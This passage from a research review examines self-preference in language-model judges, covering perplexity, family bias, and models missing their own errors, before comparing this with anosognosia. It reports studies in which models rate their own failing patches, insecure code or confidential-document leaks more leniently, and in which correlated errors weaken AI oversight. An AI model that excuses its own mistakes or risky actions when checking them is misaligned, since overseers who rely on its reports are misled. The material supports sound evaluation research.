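Errors in the human votes can also make an unbiased judge appear biased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and that the voters and an unbiased judge each get 8% of comparisons wrong, independently of each other. The voters will reject GPT-4's answer 122 times, 76 of them wrongly. In those 122 comparisons, the judge will pick GPT-4's answer about 74 times, or 60%, and the other answer 40% of the time. It will pick GPT-4's answer in 92% of the remaining 878 comparisons. Its bias score will be 0.92 − 0.40, or 0.52.

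Those figures are invented, but the problem is general. When a model nearly always writes the better answer, a large share of its recorded losses are voting errors, and a good judge will disagree with them. When a model nearly always writes the worse answer, the same errors produce a negative score. Two of the three judges with negative scores, Dolly and StableLM, were probably the weakest writers of the eight. The measure seems to partly reflect how well a judge writes, so 0.520 is not a reliable estimate of GPT-4's self-preference.

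One example from Wataoka and colleagues suggests a difference in taste. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Both lists were fine, so the choice depended on whether the disclaimer was worth including.

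### Perplexity and the judges' choices

To test whether familiarity was responsible, Wataoka and colleagues computed each judge's perplexity on both answers in a pair, given the user's question. They sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in perplexity. In each bin, they compared how often the judge picked the first answer with how often the human voters did.

Four judges (the two Vicuna models, Koala and a Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project) favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than the voters did. Wataoka and colleagues then split the comparisons into those that included the judge's own answer and those that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, each of these four judges was about as likely to choose another model's answer as its own. All the judges in this analysis also had lower perplexity, on average, on their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded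 that self-preference exists because judges prefer familiar text.

This is the most direct support for the familiarity hypothesis, but it leaves out GPT-4, the most important judge. The probabilities needed to compute perplexity were not available for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the analysis covers only the six open models. Some of these had little self-preference to explain. Vicuna-7B's bias score was near zero, so almost any theory would predict similar curves for its own and other models' answers.

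Wataoka and colleagues also ran the comparison with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose choices followed perplexity more closely than the voters' choices did. But the dataset contained no answers by these models, so the runs could not show whether the models treated their own text like other text of equal perplexity.

The comparison with voters has the same weakness as Panickssery and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with human raters. Disagreement among the voters flattens their curve, so a more consistent judge would have a steeper curve even if it had no bias towards familiar text.

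Wataoka and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation for GPT-4. In the cases they inspected, GPT-4 tended to favour its own answers on matters of style, such as whether to state premises before answering. They suggest that an advanced model may reward answers that follow the policies it learned in training. Such answers would probably also have low perplexity for that model, but the low perplexity would be a by-product of the policies rather than the reason for the preference.

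### Preference for a judge's own family

A newer study, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), had models judge answers written by other models, including some from their own family. It used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text, so it could not favour an answer for being its own, though it might still recognise its family's style.

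Answer quality complicates the measurement of family preference, as it does GPT-4's score, because a strong family wins often whoever is judging. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. Qwen wrote the best answers, and its judge appears to have a large bias of 0.160. That judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the others an average of 0.460, since a judge's average support for the four families always adds up to 2.00 in this design. Yi wrote the worst answers, and its judge appears to have no bias, having given Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501.

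Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the family that wrote the answers fixed and change the judge:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

The other judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's answers 0.421. The corrected preference is 0.076 for both Qwen (0.620 − 0.544) and Yi (0.497 − 0.421). It is 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. The average is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

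The correction removes quality differences between the families to the extent that the four judges share the same standards. Two human annotators provided an independent check: on 248 comparisons where they agreed, adding their verdict to the regression changed the coefficient for family only from 0.370 to 0.382. Repeating the judgments with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average preference of 6.6 points.

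The size of the effect depends on how inconsistent verdicts are counted and which judges are included. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of comparisons when the order changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which hides any family preference in those pairs. Among the remaining comparisons the preference was 21.1 points, but far more of these verdicts came from the Qwen judge, which reversed less often, than from the Gemma judge. Excluding the Qwen judge lowered the main estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

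Family preference also appears when judges mark against rubrics. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, most judges overrated programs written by models from their own family. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark it as passing if it came from GPT-oss-120B, a model in the same family, as if it came from an unrelated model. Not all of this is favouritism, because GPT-oss-120B writes strong code and its mistakes are probably harder to spot than most. But on medical answers, the two Llama judges were less lenient towards their own family than towards others.

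### How much of the family preference goes with likelihood

Awuni and colleagues recorded the average log-probability per token that each judge gave to each answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so text from a judge's own family was much easier for the judge to predict.

They then tested how much of the family preference remained when a regression accounted for this difference. With controls for quality, style and length, coming from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding a variable for how much more likely the judge found one answer than its opponent reduced the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The remaining preference was still statistically significant. Likelihood also predicted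 the verdicts well.

Awuni and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from this that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In a regression that models odds, a coefficient can change when another variable is added, even if the new variable explains none of the original effect. Likelihood could also predict the verdict without affecting it if the two share a common cause, such as training that teaches a family both to write in a certain style and to value it.

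The true share could be larger as well as smaller. Awuni and colleagues computed likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer. If the rest of the answer also affected how familiar it was to the judge, the regression would attribute some of the effect of familiarity to family.

### Preferences that remain at equal perplexity

Pombal and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly on self-preference, using rubrics and nine open judges. They sorted all the outputs each judge marked into four groups by the judge's perplexity. Within each group, they calculated the ratio of how often the judge wrongly passed its own outputs to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

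If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio in each group should be about 1. In the group with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 on programming problems, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on instruction-following, where the interval included 1. Only the programming result is therefore a serious problem for the hypothesis. The three groups with higher perplexity provide little evidence because they contained few of the judges' own outputs.

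Self-recognition, which Pombal and colleagues also linked to self-preference, separated the programming cases more clearly. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges claimed as their own and 0.72 for their own programs that they did not claim. This supports recognition over familiarity as the explanation, although the quality heuristic could also produce it. A quarter of all outputs is also a wide group, and a judge's own programs may have had the lowest perplexity within it, so the comparison may not have been at equal perplexity.

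Judges' preferences between languages offer another test. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges multiple-choice questions with a right answer and a wrong one. One answer was in English and the other was in one of 14 other languages. Most judges leaned towards the English answer, whether or not it was right. English dominates the training data of most models, so low perplexity might have explained the whole preference.

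How easy the text was to predict explained only part of the preferences of M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages. When it compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its choices. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

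Zhou and colleagues call the correlation slight, but it is about as large as the one Ohi and colleagues treated as a strong bias in GPT-3.5. The two are not directly comparable, because Ohi and colleagues had subtracted the human scores. Perplexity is also hard to measure on such short answers, since a correct answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style and measured perplexity only on the part that carried the content. They acknowledge that the remaining noise may make perplexity look less important than it is, and language more important.

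The Yoruba result also has a simpler explanation. A judge that can barely read Yoruba has good reason to be unsure of a Yoruba answer. The study shows that judges have preferences other than for familiar text, but not what drives self-preference between two English answers.

### Predictable text may be better text

The main difficulty for the familiarity hypothesis is that predictable text may also be better. Clumsy phrases, wrong words and contradictions make a text both worse and harder to predict. The experts who rated news summaries gave their highest marks to the more predictable ones, so a judge that also favours predictable summaries may be right.

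Subtracting human scores helps only if those scores capture everything that makes a text good. A hurried voter may miss an error that raises the text's perplexity and that the judge detects. The judge will then seem to favour predictable text when it is penalising the error.

Research on search engines has gone further in separating predictability from quality. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied retrievers, language models that score how well a document matches a search query. The study used Llama 2 to rewrite the same human-written documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, meaning it was easier to predict, and human annotators found that quality varied little. One retriever, ANCE, gave the more predictable versions higher scores. Across the temperature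 settings, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect with instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects when an experiment is not possible. The method needs a variable that affects the score only by changing perplexity, and they used whether a person or a model had written the document. Lower perplexity raised the scores in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, significantly in 10. However, the method attributes the entire difference in scores between human and model-written documents to perplexity. If a model's rewriting also makes a document clearer or better organised, the estimate will be too large. The temperature experiment is better evidence because a model wrote all the versions. The result may also not apply to judges, because retrievers measure relevance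 rather than quality.

### An attempt to hold quality fixed

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for the same preference in judges of short stories and found little. They tested two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training. Post-training made the stories more predictable. When measured with a base model from the other family, surprisal per token was 7% to 9% lower for the post-trained OLMo-2 models' stories than for the OLMo-2 base model's. For Zephyr, it was 24% to 25% lower.

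Each model also judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 judges slightly preferred the more predictable one, by about 2.3 percentage points on an average pair for the base model. The Zephyr judges slightly preferred the less predictable one. Training did not increase the preference for predictable stories by as much as one point in any judge, but with only ten prompts, the data could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

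The wording of the question mattered far more. When asked which story was "more creative", one Zephyr judge preferred a version with its words in random order to the original in 87% of pairs. A scrambled story is very hard to predict, so the preference for low-perplexity text evidently doesn't hold for every question.

These results do not rule out the familiarity hypothesis for self-preference, since no judge read its own family's stories. The models are also small, and the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories could hide behind a preference for better-trained writers. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried to build pairs by a single writer, the final Zephyr model, that differed in predictability but not in quality. They tried three methods:

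- Asking the model for an improbable story did not work. The stories came out, if anything, slightly more predictable than usual.
- Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories much less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs. But in a blind reading of four pairs, those stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. In one of them, a river that appears on a map has not existed for centuries and is also missing from the map.
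- Choosing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability gave a smaller gap, and two of the four less predictable stories in the blind reading were badly incoherent.

The two authors read the stories blind and preferred the more predictable one in six of the eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might have been right, so the authors did not run any judges on these pairs. Eight pairs are too few to show how closely predictability and quality go together in general, but this result shows that temperature alone is a poor way to separate the two in stories.

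### What would separate the explanations

Awuni and colleagues also call for an experiment that changes predictability while holding quality fixed. To explain self-preference, the experiment would need text from the judge and from another model, each in a version the judge finds easy to predict and one it finds hard. People or automatic tests would have to confirm that all four texts were equally good. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should prefer the easy version whoever wrote it, and have no preference between its own text and another model's at the same perplexity. If recognition is the cause, the judge should still prefer its own text at the same perplexity, provided it can still recognise that text.

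Using two judges would make the test stronger. Researchers could pick pairs in which one text is easier for the first judge to predict and the other is easier for the second. The quality of each text is the same for both judges. If each judge tended to choose the text it could predict more easily, a difference in quality could not explain why their choices differed, though a difference in the judges' standards could.

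Programs and mathematical solutions are probably the best material, because a test can confirm that a reworded version still gives the same result. The matched-error comparisons already include pairs where the judge's answer and another model's contain the same mistake. Measuring the judge's perplexity on both answers would show whether the three large models that favoured their own version also had lower perplexity on it.

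## Does a model miss errors because the text is its own?

A model that checks its own wrong answer and passes it may do so for at least three reasons:

- **Ignorance.** The gap in knowledge or skill that led to the mistake also keeps the model from noticing it.
- **Familiarity.** The mistake looks plausible because the text is easy for the model to predict.
- **Leniency.** The model goes easier on text that stands as its own, either because of its place in the conversation or because of what the prompt says about it.

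Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If ignorance is the cause, the model should accept the same mistake regardless of who wrote it or where it appears. If familiarity is the cause, the model should accept its own version of a mistake more readily than another model's version. If leniency is the cause, moving the text unchanged from the assistant turn to a user turn should make the model stricter. The comparison with anosognosia depends mainly on familiarity, which would correspond to the patient's prior expectation.

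### Favouring a mistake without recognising it

Suppose a question has three possible answers, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first answer is wrong and the second is right. The model draws its answer at random according to these probabilities. Later it judges an answer by the same probabilities, with no information about who wrote it. Its expected credence in its own answer is:

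0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

If the answer instead comes from a writer who picks each of the three answers with equal probability, the expected credence is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3, or 0.33. The model seems to favour its own answers by 21 percentage points, although it cannot recognise them.

The same happens if we look only at wrong answers. When the model's own answer is wrong, it is the first answer seven times out of eight, so the average credence is (0.49 + 0.01)/0.8, or about 0.63. If we pick one of the two wrong answers with equal probability, the average is 0.40. A judge can therefore accept its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes just because it tends to give the wrong answers to which it assigns more credence.

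Familiarity can affect a judge through an answer's wording. Suppose the 0.7 for the wrong answer is split between two wordings, 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. A judge that considers only the claim gives both versions a credence of 0.7, but a judge swayed by how predictable the words are prefers the first, which the model would usually write. Under the strictest form of the matched-error control, only three of eleven judges showed such a preference.

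A model judging its own text doesn't have to rely on the probabilities it used to write it. For example, solving an equation may take many steps, while checking a proposed solution only requires substituting it. How much a model's ignorance keeps it from finding its own errors therefore depends on how often checking lets it approach the problem differently.

### When checking repeats the mistake

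Questions about medical images offer little of that advantage, because the checker has to find the same detail in the same scan. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer such questions and then judge all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had produced. Each judgment used a new conversation that did not name the answer's author. A regression controlled for how readily each judge accepted wrong answers in general and how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

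All six models still accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a judge with a 50% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer would have a 70% to 90% chance of accepting its own.

Models could miss many of these errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without showing them their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers were the same as the original mistake or compatible with it. A model that would repeat a mistake is probably less likely to reject it when checking the answer.

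Jin and colleagues also tested whether the models favoured all their own answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The models favoured their own right answers, but they favoured their own wrong answers by 7.1 percentage points more on average. Three of the six models showed this extra preference clearly. Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference cannot fully explain why the models accept their own mistakes, and they do not identify the mechanism.

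A model's lack of knowledge could produce both preferences. Its own right answers are to questions it can answer, while other models' right answers include some to questions it would get wrong. That alone would lead it to accept its own right answers more often.

A model can show almost no uncertainty that would help detect some of its mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each wrong answer, sampled 15 more answers to the same question, and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer of the other errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

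Self-consistent errors were also harder for the models to detect. Tan and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its own answers were true, its AUROC was 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones.

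This may help explain why stronger models are often more likely to miss their own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied how 37 models checked solutions to problems from nine tests of reasoning and knowledge. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model from their family had written it, but slightly less likely if it came from another family.

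Lu and colleagues measure the value of a checker by its gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17 points. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points. In the study, models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker from another model family. The gain was also smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

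Reasoning models may gain little from checking their own work because they have already checked it once. A model that misses a mistake the first time is likely to miss it again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### The same mistake in two places

To find out whether a model fails to correct mistakes that it is able to correct, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The measure is:

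blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | mistake in assistant turn) / P(right final answer | mistake in user turn)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 65.2% of school mathematics problems when the mistake was in the user turn and 1.9% when it was in the assistant turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. On harder problems it solved 18.1% and 2.0%, a blind spot of 89%. Because the measure is a ratio, it makes the 16-point gap on the harder problems look nearly as serious as the 63-point gap on the school problems.

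Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The tests used 286 trivial questions with wrong answers such as "1 + 1 = 3", 1,313 school problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made on their own. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the average share of correct final answers, including for a version in which Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake in the assistant turn.

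| Problems | Mistake in user turn | Mistake in assistant turn | Assistant turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the mistakes in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

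Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the models corrected the same mistakes in the user turn. Familiarity cannot explain it either, because the text is identical in both places and these models would be unlikely to write "1 + 1 = 3".

The remaining explanation is the text's place in the conversation, but its effect may not be leniency. In the assistant-turn version, nobody asks the model to check anything, and it can end its turn after "The answer is 3.", whereas a user's message calls for a reply. The gap may therefore arise because the models do not start checking, rather than because they check and let the mistake pass. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which supports this reading because the word prompts a second look without changing whose turn it is.

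The training data also support this explanation. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the example replies used for post-training. The median count was zero in typical sets for ordinary assistants and between 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut its blind spot by 76.0% and raised its accuracy on school problems with a mistake in the assistant turn from 1.9% to 36.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so 64.5% is not a good estimate of their blind spot.

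Tsui also looked inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the effect of whose turn a mistake appears in. Tsui subtracted the average activations for mistakes in the user turn from those for the same mistakes in the assistant turn, and called the result the conversational-role direction. Steering the models away from the assistant-turn end of this direction, at the last token of the mistake, made them correct more mistakes in their own turn. At a moderate strength, accuracy on school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8% for Llama and from 19.0% to 31.4% for Qwen. Steering equally strongly in a random direction had almost no effect.

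The direction also worked on problems that Tsui had not used to find it, but it closed only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the word seems to prompt corrections in some other way. Because text in a user turn always comes before the reply, Tsui could not separate the effect of whose turn contained the mistake from the effect of its position relative to the reply.

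Inserted mistakes show what a model could correct but reveal little about the mistakes it makes naturally. Tsui therefore gave three models with seven or eight billion parameters their own wrong answers in the user turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. On one test, leaving out the two hardest sets of problems raised the range from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

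These low rates suggest that a small model misses most of its natural mistakes because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. Tsui is more cautious and calls the mistakes that remain uncorrected ambiguous. There are two further reasons for caution. The model had also written the text in the user turn, so familiarity could have made the mistakes look plausible there too. The measure also counts only correct final answers, so it would miss cases where a model noticed its mistake but could not fix it.

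### Rating an action in the turn that contains it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked directly for a verdict. Their ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how correct or how risky an action was on a ten-point scale. They saw the action in one of three layouts:

- In the baseline, a user turn in a new conversation contained the action.
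- In the previous-turn layout, the action stood in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn layout, the model produced the action and its rating in a single reply.

One set of actions was patches (proposed code changes) that GPT-5 wrote for real software problems. Running each project's tests showed which patches worked. In the baseline, GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout, mainly because GPT-5 gave failing patches higher ratings than in the baseline.

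Neither ignorance nor familiar wording alone easily explains this result, because GPT-5 could detect its failing patches when they were in a user turn. However, 0.99 is remarkably high for ratings made without running the tests. The failures may have been unusually easy to spot, and ignorance could matter much more when failures are subtle.

The layout also affected judgments of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to do something insecure in code comments, and kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

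Khullar and colleagues report that the effect is strongest for on-policy text. In one comparison they use to show this, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy case, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy case. Claude's AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both assistant-turn layouts. But the two cases used different judges, so Claude may simply be less sensitive to the layout than GPT-5.

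A larger experiment by Khullar and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each judge's ratings of the same patch in the baseline and assistant-turn layouts. Each model rated patches by every model. In the assistant turn, ratings became more favourable mainly when the judge had written the patch. A general tendency to give milder ratings in that layout would have raised the ratings of other models' patches too.

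Placing off-policy text (text the judge did not write) in the assistant turn could make the judge harsher. When the models rated the harmfulness of off-policy essays, seven of the ten were stricter on average in the assistant-turn layouts, by up to 2.42 points. However, some models were more lenient about off-policy actions in simulated computer use.

It is unclear why on-policy text should matter so much. The entropy gap that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured was largest in the assistant turn, so familiarity and position could reinforce each other. A model might also detect that inserted text doesn't match what it would have written, and then judge the text as someone else's. Khullar and colleagues did not measure perplexity or entropy, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

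The results of Khullar and colleagues also seem to conflict with Tsui's, which show that position has a large effect on whether a model corrects a mistake it did not write. This is probably because Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, whereas Tsui's models had to start a correction unprompted. A model that doesn't correct an inserted mistake unprompted may still judge it severely when asked. The difference in task would also explain why Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models, while giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

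### Position and stated authorship

Telling a judge that it wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a user turn and described it as the judge's own work, described it as another model's, or did not say who wrote it. A judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on the ten-point scale across these conditions. Placing the judge's own patches in the assistant turn shifted ratings far more.

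This result is close in size to the one from the label experiments by Chae and colleagues, where the gap between the two labels was only 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The results appear to contradict each other because one looks small beside the effect of position, while the other looks important with nothing else in the prompt changed.

A sharper conflict comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then chose again after advice from a fictitious second model. In some runs the conversation still contained the first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Its confidence in the first answer was also about 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to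 1, when that answer was visible.

The hidden condition controls for ignorance, because the model has the same knowledge in both conditions. The wording of the first answer can hardly matter, since it is just "a" or "b" in a fixed sentence. The result is therefore unusually clear evidence that a model sticks to an answer because the answer is presented as its own.

When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A statement about authorship eliminated the bias in this experiment but had little effect in the other.

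Both results can hold if a model treats an answer in the conversation as its own unless the prompt says otherwise. Khullar and colleagues added labels to text in a user turn, where there was little bias to remove and the words "you wrote this" were not enough to create it. Kumaran and colleagues started with a strong bias and removed its basis. Nobody has yet combined the two manipulations by telling a judge that a patch in its own assistant turn came from another model. The tasks also differ, since one involves keeping an earlier choice and the other involves rating a piece of work.

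A further test by Kumaran and colleagues supports the distinction between not checking an answer and checking it but missing the error. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. When asked for a final answer, the model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases and its real answer in 8.8%, so it was evidently not just copying whatever answer appeared in its turn.

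If position matters mainly for mistakes the model itself generated, then a model asked to review its work should find inserted mistakes about equally well in a new conversation and in the original one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) provides a weak test. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing, each with five inserted errors. Its F1 score for finding them was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, and the difference was not significant. Song excluded one of the original runs because its records could not be verified as the model's output, and the other runs also lack raw output, so the result is at most consistent with the other findings.

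### Mistakes that models share

If a judge misses many mistakes because it doesn't know the right answer, it should also miss them when another model makes them. The sum from the worked example, Σ p·q, gives the judge's expected credence in the writer's answer, where p is the judge's probabilities and q is the writer's. This credence is higher for a writer that shares the judge's mistake than for one that is usually right. It is 0.54 when the writer is the judge itself, as before, 0.49 for a similar writer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only 0.24 for a writer that gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each.

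Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity from this sum. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average of Σ p·q over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and on a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 0.03, for a total of 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce.

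Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After an adjustment for the answering models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

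The correlation does not show that shared mistakes cause the higher marks. Similar models may also write in similar ways, so familiarity could still explain some of the effect. Goel and colleagues say that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for grading other models. The judging model never read the other models' text, so style could not affect the grades. This method still overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. Some apparent family preference can therefore come from shared wrong answers alone.

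Different models often give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The most accurate models agreed most often when wrong, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models when they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

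Two features of multiple-choice tests may inflate these figures. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would pick the same wrong answer more often than if they chose among the wrong options at random. The answer key may also contain errors. On those questions, accurate models would agree on the true answer and be counted as sharing a mistake, which would make errors seem more alike as models improve.

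On open-ended questions, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors for Llama3.1-70B. Questions without listed options have far more possible wrong answers, and the larger model probably made fewer mistakes, both of which would lower the overlap. The result covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that many of the errors a model makes consistently are specific to that model.

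More recent work has measured overlap in the judges' verdicts themselves. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models also made overlapping errors when marking against rubrics. The overlap persisted in each vendor's more capable models, and language models made nearly all the errors that one decision model had made confidently. Shared training could explain the overlap, but so could unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the standard.

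If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, a judge in a matched-error control will accept other models' wrong answers about as often as its own. The difference between the two rates would then be small even if the judge missed nearly all of its own mistakes.

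## How far does the comparison with anosognosia hold?

A model that approves its own wrong answer somewhat resembles a patient who insists that a paralysed arm has just moved. In both cases, the expectation behind the attempt may also influence the judgment of whether it succeeded. How much the comparison explains depends on what causes anosognosia, which researchers still disagree about.

### The clinical condition

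Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body. A patient with anosognosia for hemiplegia does not acknowledge the paralysis, which is usually on the left side after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, cite rates of 32% very soon after right-sided brain damage, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, gives a rate of 10% to 18% for patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke.

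Doctors diagnose anosognosia by interview. On the scale that Pacella and colleagues used, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked about their general health, 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their left limbs, 2 if they acknowledge it only after an examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they don't acknowledge it even then. Patients who score 2 or 3 count as anosognosic.

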